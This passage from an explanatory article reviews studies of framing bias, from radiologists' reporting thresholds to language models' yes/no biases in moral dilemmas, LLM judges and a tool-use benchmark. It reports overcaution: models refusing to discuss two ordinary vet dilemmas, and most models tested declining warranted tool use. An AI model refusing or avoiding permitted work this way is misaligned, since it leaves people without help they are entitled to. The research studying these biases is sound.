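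The stated number did change how the radiologists searched. When they expected more abnormal films, they looked at more points on each film and spent longer on it. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* later used the figures from this experiment and a similar one by the same group, but only for normal films, where no finding could cut the search short. Readers spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a film at the lowest stated number and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest. They changed when they stopped looking, which is a separate decision from how much evidence to require before reporting something.

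In practice, nobody tells radiologists how many of the day's films are abnormal, but a patient's history gives a vaguer hint. Mello-Thoms, Reed and colleagues tested its effect in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*. They divided 33 radiologists into three groups and had everyone look for signs of cancer on the same 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which contained a nodule. The radiologists were told that the patients had previously had cancer, told that they were applying for a visa, or given no history. Each group read the set twice, under two of these conditions, and half of its members took them in the opposite order.

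The ten radiologists who compared cancer patients with visa applicants had lower specificity for the cancer patients (P = 0.02). Their individual results show that they wrongly marked an average of about 18 of the 37 clear films when they thought the patients had a history of cancer, and about 13 when they thought the same people wanted a visa. Eight of the ten wrongly marked more films for the cancer patients. They also located slightly more of the 10 nodules for the cancer patients, 6.3 against 5.8. If location sensitivity is treated as an ordinary hit rate, a shift along one curve would give about 7.1, but a shortfall of less than one nodule means little with only ten in the set. The JAFROC scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.84).

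This result looks like a lower threshold for patients at higher risk, but the evidence is weak. It was the only significant result of nine, from three comparisons on three measures each. Even if the histories had no effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one P value of 0.02 or below about one time in six. In the group that compared cancer patients with patients who had no history, the median specificity was higher for the cancer patients, at 0.54 against 0.47. Five of the ten readers in that group also have the same three scores for the cancer patients as readers in the cancer-visa group. If the groups shared some readers, the comparisons are not independent.

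### Telling radiologists how the case turned out

When a patient sues over a missed tumour, an expert witness looks at the old film already knowing that there was a tumour and where. Littlefair's *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* imitated this with 12 radiologists and 40 chest images, half of them abnormal. For the first reading, the radiologists knew only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again, without knowing they were the same. This time they read in an accompanying note that the images "were reported normal but all of these patients have a lung tumor" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge*, 2016), found on an X-ray six months later. They also learned which lobe of the lung the tumour was in.

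Readers located a median of 50% of the nodules when a lobe was named, up from 35% without this information (P = 0.02). False marks outside the named lobe fell from 219 to 68, and those inside it rose from 115 to 153. Both changes were significant.

The radiologists' verdicts on whole films hardly changed. On average, they called 72% of the abnormal films and 45% of the normal ones abnormal in the first reading, and 70% and 49% in the second, so c was about −0.22 and then −0.25. A researcher who had only those verdicts would have concluded that the note had no effect, but the radiologists had become much more willing to report something in one part of the lung and much less willing elsewhere.

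On the abnormal films, the location was a real clue that should have helped radiologists find more nodules, so the change within each lobe was not purely a threshold shift. Because the note gave them information about the answer, it resembles Loftus's leading questions more than it resembles "old?" or "new?". Its limited effect may be the most surprising result, since radiologists who had read that every patient had a tumour still called about half of the normal films normal.

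### When there is already a nodule on the scan

Radiologists who find one abnormality are less likely to report another on the same scan. This effect is called satisfaction of search, from the idea that the first finding satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. Wolfe notes that early research found this explanation wrong for the cases it tested, though later work suggests that stopping too soon accounts for some of the errors.

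Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of search from detection of pulmonary nodules in computed tomography of the chest*, measured the effect on CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin slices. Eighteen doctors in specialist training (residents and fellows) read 70 scans, half of which had subtle abnormalities of various kinds. Each doctor read the scans once unaltered and once with simulated nodules added, and the researchers scored only whether they detected the original abnormalities. A second experiment, with 14 other trainees, included more obvious abnormalities.

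With the nodules present, the trainees missed more of the original abnormalities but raised fewer false alarms. Their ROC area did not change, and their criteria became stricter. They also spent less time on the slices that contained nothing abnormal.

That last result makes a shift in "criterion" harder to interpret. A reader who looks at fewer places will notice fewer real abnormalities and fewer harmless features that look suspicious, so the true-positive and false-positive rates both fall, just as they would if the reader looked everywhere but demanded more evidence. Signal detection analysis of the final answers can't distinguish these explanations, but viewing times can help.

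On ordinary chest X-rays, adding a nodule seems to have made radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities they saw, without cutting their search short. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital films with and without an added nodule, and spent about as long on them either way (P = 0.58). Averaged over their confidence ratings, they reported 34.6% of the other abnormalities without the nodule and 29.0% with it, while their false alarms about other abnormalities fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. From these rates, the formulas for d' and c give a small change in d', from about 0.80 to 0.89, and a rise in c from about +0.80 to +1.00.

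Prompts from software may have a similar effect. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues gave readers prompts that pointed to the nodules. The readers' threshold for reporting other abnormalities was stricter than in earlier experiments without prompts, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). It was also a comparison between separate studies, which is weaker than one within a single group of readers.

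### Praising or criticising the software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas of an image for a human reader to check. People tend to rely on it too much, missing cancers that it doesn't mark and raising false alarms where it marks healthy tissue. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested whether describing the benefits or the drawbacks of CAD would change this.

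Their observers were members of the University of Warwick's participant pool, not radiologists. Average ages in the three experiments were between 18 and 24, and none of the participants had training in reading mammograms. To make the task possible, the researchers pasted a few example masses into normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognise them. A red box stood in for CAD, and each experiment had 40 participants, half of whom read about the benefits and half about the costs.

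In Experiment 1, one group read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other group read that using it incorrectly is likely to make them miss a cancer. The difference in instructions had no significant effect on misses, false alarms, d' or c.

Experiment 2 used much stronger wording. One group read that the boxes had predicted cancers accurately and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. The box was in the right place on 60 of the 100 images with a cancer, in the wrong place on 20 and absent from 20. It also appeared on 25 of the 100 images without a cancer.

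What the instruction changed depended on the box:

| CAD box | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| In the right place | No significant difference | Stricter after the warning (p = 0.03) |
| In the wrong place | Higher after the warning (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| No box | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The shift in c for correct boxes must come from the false-alarm rate, because the two groups missed about equally many of the correctly boxed cancers. Participants who had read the warning did raise fewer false alarms on cancer-free images with a box. For misplaced boxes, d' was higher because someone who distrusts the box will search the rest of the image and may find the cancer there. These participants were less likely to be looking in the wrong place, but they were no better at recognising a cancer once they looked at it.

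Experiment 3 repeated the strong wording with a cancer on only 10% of the images. The criterion shifted overall. Participants who had read the warning raised fewer false alarms than those who had not, but missed about as many cancers.

The strong version of this framing moved both quantities, but it was also an instruction, since it told people to follow or ignore the boxes. The mild version, which only described CAD, had no measurable effect. No group got a neutral description, so we can't tell whether the warning made people more careful or the praise made them less so. We also don't know whether trained radiologists, who have their own experience of CAD's mistakes, would respond to either.

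### When targets are rare

About half of the images in a typical reader study are abnormal, whereas only three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Wolfe describes an experiment that gave radiologists the same 100 mammography cases, 50 of them with cancer, under two conditions. In one, the radiologists read the cases together as a test set. In the other, the researchers slipped the cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, with the radiologists' consent and with safeguards. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than double the rate in the test set, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

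A stricter criterion would produce more misses and fewer false alarms. Non-experts searching X-ray-like images for tools also missed more targets and made fewer false alarms when the target appeared on 2% of trials instead of 50%, and the shift reversed at very high rates. Wolfe thinks the criterion is an important part of the effect but not all of it, and baggage-screening experiments suggest that d' may be unreliable when targets are so rare. The two mammography conditions also differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was, since one was a test and the other was ordinary clinical work.

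Thresholds move even when nobody changes the instructions or the patients. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, but 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break. The share of cancers they detected did not fall measurably. The criterion c rose during the session without a corresponding change in sensitivity, d'.

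These were observations of routine work, but the data came from a trial in which two experts read the same cases in opposite orders for half of the women. The recall rate fell with time for both experts, so the fall can't be explained just by healthier women coming at the end of a session. An expert who reads 200 films under one instruction and then 200 under another could easily show a difference in threshold that the wording didn't cause.

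### Which changes moved the criterion alone?

| What changed | Observers | Discrimination | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nodules only, instead of any abnormality | 10 radiologists | JAFROC fell, which a threshold shift could also cause | Probably more lenient |
| Stated number of abnormal films | 22 radiologists | No significant change in AUC | Left open by AUC |
| Cancer history instead of visa application | 10 radiologists | No significant change in JAFROC | More lenient, on thin evidence |
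| Tumour and its lobe disclosed | 12 radiologists | Better location of nodules | Unchanged for whole films, but more lenient in the named lobe |
| Nodule added to a CT scan | 32 trainees | No change in ROC area | Stricter |
| Strong warning about CAD | 40 untrained participants | Higher when the box was misplaced | Stricter when the box was right |

The clearest shift in only the criterion came from adding a nodule to the image, without changing the instruction. Among the changes in what readers were told, the cancer history came closest to producing such a shift, but the evidence is one significant result out of nine. Strongly warning readers about CAD and telling them the tumour's location both changed where they looked, and therefore how much they could find.

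None of these studies compared a presence question with an absence question. Robinson and colleagues came nearest, but both of their instructions asked radiologists to report findings and differed only in which findings counted. An absence question would have asked them to certify that a film was free of nodules. Radiologists might hesitate to do that, and so report more nodules than when asked to find them. Mill and O'Connor's finding that people are cautious about giving the answer named in the question would predict this, but Robinson and colleagues saw more false positives when they named the nodule, which if anything hints at the opposite. The direct comparison is easier with medical image models, which can answer both questions about thousands of films with no memory carried from one question to the next.

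## Do language models contradict themselves when a question is reversed, and why?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models the same moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite course of action could reverse a model's advice. People did not show this bias, which is also the opposite of acquiescence, the tendency to agree seen in surveys.

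404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be phrased as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, because the first answer means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

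### The yes-no bias in moral advice

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies. The first compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 dilemmas, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing over acting, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more often than people. The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and also found a bias toward answering "no".

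The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Some questions were about doing something and others about not doing it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that extra training did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is therefore the likely source, at least in this family of models, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

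Omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias toward answering "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether you will have your friend do it. In the second, your friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

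Lee and colleagues counted answering "no" to both versions of a question as omission bias, and found rates from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. A model that tended to answer "no" regardless of the question would get the same score. To tell these two biases apart, researchers would need a version in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

### Asking a judge "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?"

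Developers often use language models to judge other models' output, and a contradiction in those judgments could change which answers pass. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges. The models judged whether an answer was truthful, whether a text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave concrete help with a prohibited goal. The first three tasks had 1,000 items each, and the last had 300.

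Each model judged every item twice, once with a question such as "Is this text toxic?" and once with its reversal, "Is this text non-toxic?" It had to write a one-sentence reason and then answer "yes" or "no". The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which it gave the same answer to both questions.

Averaged over the four tasks, the contradiction rate was 5.69% for GPT-5-mini, 5.77% for GPT-5 and 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested. Larger models were generally more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version.

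Hwang and colleagues also measured each model's bias toward "yes" or "no" by subtracting 50% from its overall share of "yes" answers. All four Llama models leaned toward "yes", by 0.19 to 2.41 percentage points. All four OpenAI models leaned toward "no", by 0.57 to 1.38 points. The Qwen models ranged from 18.22 points toward "no" to 2.19 points toward "yes".

An inconsistent model has said either "yes" twice or "no" twice. The inconsistency rate is the sum of these two shares, and the bias is half the difference between them, so it is possible to work out both shares:

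| Model | Average inconsistency | Bias (points) | "Yes" twice | "No" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 | 31.9% | 31.5% |

The last two columns are approximate. They don't add up exactly to the average inconsistency because they weight every item equally, while the average weights every task equally, including the small one on prohibited goals.

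GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have almost the same inconsistency rate, but GPT-5's contradictions are more one-sided. GPT-5 answered "no" to both versions of a question nearly four times as often as it answered "yes" to both, compared with about twice as often for GPT-5-mini. Llama 3.2 1B leaned toward "yes" by about 13 items out of 3,300, which could easily be chance.

### What an inconsistency rate mixes together

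An observer can contradict itself because of bias, random error, or both. The invented radiologist in the first section gave contradictory answers on 48 of 200 films, an inconsistency rate of 24%, and every contradiction was a "no" to both questions. A radiologist with no bias, but whose judgment of doubtful films wavered between readings, could also reach 24% by answering "yes" twice on 24 films and "no" twice on another 24. The inconsistency rate is the same, although the first radiologist has a bias of −12 points and the second has none.

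A steady lean toward "no" would never make a model answer "yes" to both versions of a question, so "yes, yes" answers must have another cause. If that cause produced equally many "no, no" answers in GPT-5-mini, it accounts for about 3.8 of the model's 5.5 percentage points of inconsistency, and a lean toward "no" accounts for the remaining 1.7. On this rough estimate, most of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency has no overall direction, while the lean accounts for somewhat more than half of GPT-5's.

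Some of the inconsistency that shows no overall direction may come from biases that cancel out across tasks. A model could lean toward "yes" on grammar and toward "no" on truthfulness, and the average would hide both. After accounting for each model's general lean, Hwang and colleagues found that models agreed more on the grammar and toxicity tasks and rejected more on the other two.

Randomness explains few of these contradictions, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran that model three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. But rewording a question can also change the answer to a borderline item, in either direction, and the change may recur on every run. Repeating the same wording would not reveal this effect.

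Guessing can't explain inconsistency rates above 50%, since a model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 91.55% of the grammar items, so it must usually have given the same answer whether the question said "correct" or "incorrect". It may have repeated one word regardless of the sentence, or judged the sentence and ignored the negation. Both would produce the same inconsistency rate.

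GPT-5's explanations suggest that a contradiction can involve more than the final "yes" or "no". One item was a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing its specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, on the ground that the description was generic. GPT-5's reasoning before it answers is hidden, so we can't tell whether it interpreted the response differently the second time or chose "yes" first and then found a reason.

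All four tasks use items with known labels, so Hwang and colleagues could have calculated hit and false-alarm rates for each wording. They report neither sensitivity (d') nor the decision threshold (c). Their results show that reversing a question changes models' answers, but not whether it shifted the models' decision threshold or made them worse at the task.

### A verdict, a word and a place on the page

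When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", a model might favour "no" because it is the negative verdict, because of the word itself, or because it is the option printed last. Asking the same question a thousand times would measure the total bias precisely but wouldn't show where it comes from.

The labels on the options can also affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)".

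Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these influences by varying them independently. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. The first version appeared in July 2026. The November revision covers 1.35 million trials on ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

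There were so many trials because Huang used 226 question templates, mostly in matched versions, and repeated each several times. When models rated the dilemmas on a numerical scale, about 90% of the variation in a typical configuration's ratings of a dilemma came from differences between wordings, and the rest came from differences between repeats of the same wording.

### Flip pairs

Huang's basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that differ only in one verb: "Do you approve" of an action, and "Do you oppose" it? A "yes" to the first endorses the action, and so does a "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the share of runs in which the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the share when "no" is. Then

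z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 for a model that always rejects the action to +1 for one that always endorses it. The bias, b, is zero if the wording makes no difference. In Huang's convention, b is negative when the model leans toward "no", because that lowers p₊ and raises p₋.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the approve question in 30 of 100 runs and "no" to the oppose question in 80 of 100. Then p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 0.80, which gives z = +0.10 and b = −0.50. The model slightly favours the action but has a strong tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the approve question would conclude that the model was against the action.

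More simply, b equals twice the overall share of "yes" answers, minus 1. In the example, the model said "yes" in 30% of runs on one question and 20% on the other, an average of 25%, so b = 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.50.

Comparing the two orders of the answer options splits b into two parts. Suppose the model's b is −0.50 when the prompt ends "yes or no" and −0.10 when it ends "no or yes". The average, −0.30, is the part that doesn't depend on position. Half the difference, −0.20, is the pull toward whichever option comes last. The two parts add up to −0.50, which Huang calls the apparent bias because an evaluator who used only the usual "yes or no" order would see that value.

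In the July version, order explained almost all of one Claude Sonnet model's apparent bias on Cheung and colleagues' original wording. The bias was −0.12 before the order was balanced and +0.01 after, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.16. Order doesn't explain the bias in every model. In the revised version, even with the order balanced, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both on the same wording, by more than 80 percentage points.

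### Replacing the words with letters

Balancing the order still leaves the word "no" tied to the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang asked models to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The eight versions combine the two verbs, the two ways of assigning the letters, and the two print orders. Each letter means "yes" in half of the versions, and each option comes first in half, so a bias toward one letter or position cancels out. Any remaining tendency to affirm or reject is verdict attachment.

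When the answers are letters, the model no longer has to write "yes" or "no", though the prompt still has to explain that "A" means yes. Huang got similar results for some models with the pairs "1"/"2" and "+"/"−".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, show why this step matters. These are the results with reasoning turned off:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
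| Apparent bias with "yes" and "no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word or its verdict | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with "A" and "B" | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" less than 5% of the time. When the answer options were letters, it no longer preferred the negative verdict and favored one of the letters instead. Its bias in the yes-no format was therefore mostly a response to the word "no" itself, and partly to the word's position.

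Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes-no format, where it answered "yes" about 46% of the time, but it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time when it answered with letters. An evaluator who only reversed the question and balanced the order would have judged Luna one of the less biased models.

These numbers are consistent with Luna having two opposing biases, one toward affirming and one toward the word "no". The −0.03 in the yes-no format would combine both. If the bias toward affirming is 0.42 in both formats and the two biases simply add, the bias toward "no" must be about 0.45, so the two almost cancel. Huang's data do not directly test whether the biases add, and the bias toward affirming could be weaker when the answers are words.

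Like Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed verdict attachment with letters (+0.26 and +0.22, both with reasoning off), while Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models were close to zero. In the July version, Huang had found verdict attachment near zero in every frontier model tested and concluded that models were not drawn toward a verdict at all, but the results from the larger set of models contradicted that conclusion.

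The Sonnet 4.5 figures are based on less complete data than the Luna figures. Huang's software could read only 81% of Sonnet 4.5's answers in the yes-no format, and 43% of the matched sets of questions were complete. The letter results for Sonnet 4.5 cover 11 of the 18 dilemmas. For Luna, every matched set in both formats was complete. Missing answers are unlikely to have created a bias as large as −0.91, but its exact size is uncertain.

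### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

An undecided person can reasonably answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so two "no" answers are not always a contradiction. Some of the yes-no bias that Huang reported might therefore be neutrality. Hwang and colleagues' questions are less prone to this problem because an answer is either truthful or not.

Huang gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains much. If Sonnet 4.5 had meant to reject both options, its "no" bias should have survived the change from words to letters, but it didn't. Neutrality alone also can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini had very different biases with the order balanced, even though nearly every dilemma was a close call for both. And when models could answer in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action.

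Huang also tested the verbs directly by replacing the approve-oppose pair with two full questions about complementary actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, and rerunning all the yes-no and label tests on three configurations. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the bias toward "no" strengthened to −0.96 and −0.94. For Luna, verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero. It also fell to +0.13 with plus and minus signs and to +0.07 with numbers.

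Luna's large verdict attachment is therefore at least partly specific to the approve-oppose wording. With the new questions, its order-balanced bias in the yes-no format fell from −0.03 to −0.29. Repeating the earlier subtraction gives a pull of about 0.42 toward the word "no", close to the 0.45 from the approve-oppose version. One plausible reading is that Luna has a fairly stable tendency to favor "no", which the approve-oppose questions masked by making it more likely to affirm.

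Random variation is too small to explain the fall. When Huang repeated identical prompts three to fourteen days apart, Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average stance changed by just 0.001. Individual answers changed in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

### Why some models only look unbiased

The more consistently a model favors one side of a dilemma, the less bias it can show. If it always endorses an action, p₊ and p₋ are both 1, so b must be 0. More generally, |b| can't exceed 1 − |z|. A small average bias may therefore mean either that the wording has little effect on the model or that the dilemmas were too easy to reveal an effect.

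To separate these possibilities, Huang first measured each model's stance without any yes-no answer, by asking how morally acceptable an action was on scales such as 0 to 10. Huang reversed the ends of the scale in half of the questions, and asked about both the action and its alternative. The resulting stance, θ, runs from −1 to +1 and varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent wordings. Huang then fitted the equations

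p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. m is how far the wording shifts the model along its own moral scale, and s is how gradually its answers change from "reject" to "endorse" as θ rises, so a model with a small s switches abruptly.

Suppose an invented model has m = −0.3 and s = 0.3. On a dilemma where θ is 0, p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b is −0.46. On a dilemma where θ is 0.9, p₊ is 0.88 and p₋ is 0.98, so b is −0.10. The model is equally susceptible to the wording in both cases, but the wording affects its answers more than four times as much on the first dilemma, where it otherwise favors neither answer.

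The shift m behaves much like a change of threshold in signal detection theory, because the same shift has the most effect in doubtful cases. Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On dilemmas selected because five simulated moral philosophies disagreed about them, the models said "no" to both versions about 30% of the time, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas.

Huang found that biases near zero had different explanations. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls, so the wording could easily have affected its answers, but its m for the answer word was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Only three of the dilemmas were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and the fit suggests that a pull toward "no" and a pull toward the first option offset each other. Claude Opus 5's answers at maximum reasoning were too decisive to allow a precise estimate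 of m. GPT-5.4-mini's result applies only to the words "yes" and "no", because it had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters.

A test on ten new dilemmas gave the method modest support. Huang used Haiku 4.5's fitted m and s to predict its average biases before looking at its answers. He predicted −0.44 for the answer-word bias and measured −0.49, and he predicted −0.37 for the position bias and measured −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position bias better.

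### Does reasoning remove the bias?

Models were often less biased toward particular words and positions when they could reason before answering. Reasoning moved the apparent bias toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and by about 0.3 in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. It also eliminated Sonnet 4.5's extra bias toward labels that were real yes-or-no words, compared with arbitrary labels.

The effect was less consistent in other models. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's pull toward the last option nearly disappeared (from −0.13 to −0.02), but its pull toward the answer word remained. Reasoning increased GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias on this measure, from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

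As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to high, its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Its apparent yes-no bias hardly changed, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, so an evaluator who tracked only that bias would have missed the improvement.

Turning on a reasoning setting also does not guarantee that the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Luna did none on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), it used a median of seven. A study that finds "no effect of reasoning" may therefore have compared two conditions in which the model hardly reasoned.

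### Letting the model answer in its own words

As an alternative to balancing words, letters and positions, Huang removes them. The model states in its own words what it would do, and the prompt forbids it from answering "yes", "no" or a letter. Other language models then classify which course of action the model chose.

The models rarely avoided choosing. In 97.5% of 23,035 responses, both classifying models agreed that the response had committed to a course. Their classifications matched on 99.3% of the responses both had scored, and they never assigned a response to opposite courses. Nearly all the doubt was about whether a response had committed at all. Because the classifiers also had to choose from labelled options, Huang checked them for the same biases. Swapping the order of their options changed none of 2,257 committed classifications.

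Across dilemmas, the stance from free text correlated with the numerical ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with z from the balanced yes-no questions. The three methods collect answers in different forms, so their agreement suggests that the models have fairly stable views that a single yes-no question can distort.

Letting a model answer in free text removes a preference for an answer word but not a preference for doing nothing, because a model with omission bias can express it just as easily in a full sentence. Free text also requires a second model call for each answer and a rule for counting hedged responses.

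### What a dilemma without a correct answer can't measure

Huang's b measures bias, but neither z nor θ measures discrimination. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so we can't calculate d' from hits and false alarms, or tell whether a change of wording made the model's judgments better or worse.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. One that approved of every action, however terrible, would answer "yes" to every approve question and "no" to every oppose question. Its b would be zero and it would never contradict itself, but it would misjudge every terrible action.

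## Does framing move a model's threshold or its discrimination?

To tell whether a wording shifts a model's threshold or worsens its discrimination, researchers need questions that have correct answers and that ask about each case in two opposite wordings. It also helps to know how strong the evidence is in each case. Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, which asks language models whether using a particular tool is warranted. Its questions have correct answers and come in both wordings.

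### A test that computes the evidence

One FlipAct question describes a very dry room, the goal of bringing it back to normal, and a person who uses a humidifier. The model answers "yes" or "no" to "Is using the humidifier a wise choice in this situation?" This is a presence question if the target is a situation that warrants the tool.

Behind the text, every situation has a state v, a whole number that is 0 when everything is normal. A slightly cold person is at −1 and a very hot one at +2. Every tool has a direction δ, either +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3, and using it moves the state to v + δμ. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it leaves things:

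ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is "yes" when ΔU is above 0. A blanket has a direction of +1 and a strength of 1, so it moves a slightly cold person from −1 to 0, and ΔU is +1. An ice bath (direction −1, strength 2) moves the same person to −3, so ΔU is −2. The ice bath moves a slightly hot person from +1 to −1, which is no closer to normal, so ΔU is 0 and the answer is "no".

Many tools appear both in a situation they improve and in one they make worse, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for. The main set has 1,880 questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes". Language models supplied the direction and strength of each tool's effect, but the rule computed every answer.

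Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that Huang used. The slope, a, is how sharply the answers change with the evidence, and it measures discrimination. The crossing point, τ, is the evidence score at which the curve passes through one half, and it serves as the criterion. A model with a positive τ is reluctant to use the tool. The two scales are closely related, since τ is about 3.22 × c/d' − 0.09. A model with a d' of 1.0 and a c of +0.5 would have a τ of about +1.5.

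The size of τ is less reliable than its sign, because the models responded mostly to whether the tool helped and hardly at all to how much. The typical model answered "yes" to 13% of questions with a score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so for those models τ is the score at which the fitted curve would reach 50% if extended. Dong and colleagues therefore use τ only to rank models and to report whether it is above or below zero.

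### Most models are reluctant to use the tool

The researchers tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Discrimination (a) generally rose with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, for example, it was 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.58 for the 32-billion one. The criterion (τ) was less closely related to size. It was +2.18 for one 24-billion-parameter release of Mistral-Small and −1.10 for another release of the same size.

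Of the 21 models with well-determined criteria, 18 had a positive τ. When the researchers replaced the word "wise" with five other phrasings, such as asking whether the tool was appropriate, τ stayed positive in at least 15 of the 16 models they retested, so that word was not responsible. But "yes" meant using the tool in every version, so the results cannot distinguish a high evidence threshold from a bias against answering "yes".

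### Separating the threshold from a preference for "no"

To tell those two apart, Dong and colleagues asked the 16 models about the same situations in three reversed wordings. One was "Is using the tool a mistake?", and the others asked whether using the tool would be an unwise choice and whether the person should avoid it. These are absence questions, because "yes" means that the situation does not warrant the tool. They then recoded the answers as "use it" or "don't use it" and fitted the curve again.

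A preference for "no" makes a model look reluctant to use the tool under the original wording and eager to use it under a reversed one. A demand for strong evidence makes it look reluctant under both. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the pull toward "no", then

τ (wise) = τ_d + b

τ (mistake) = τ_d − b

Adding the equations gives τ_d as half the sum of the two measured criteria, and subtracting them gives b as half the difference. Huang's equations for moral dilemmas have the same form, but in them a negative number means a pull toward "no".

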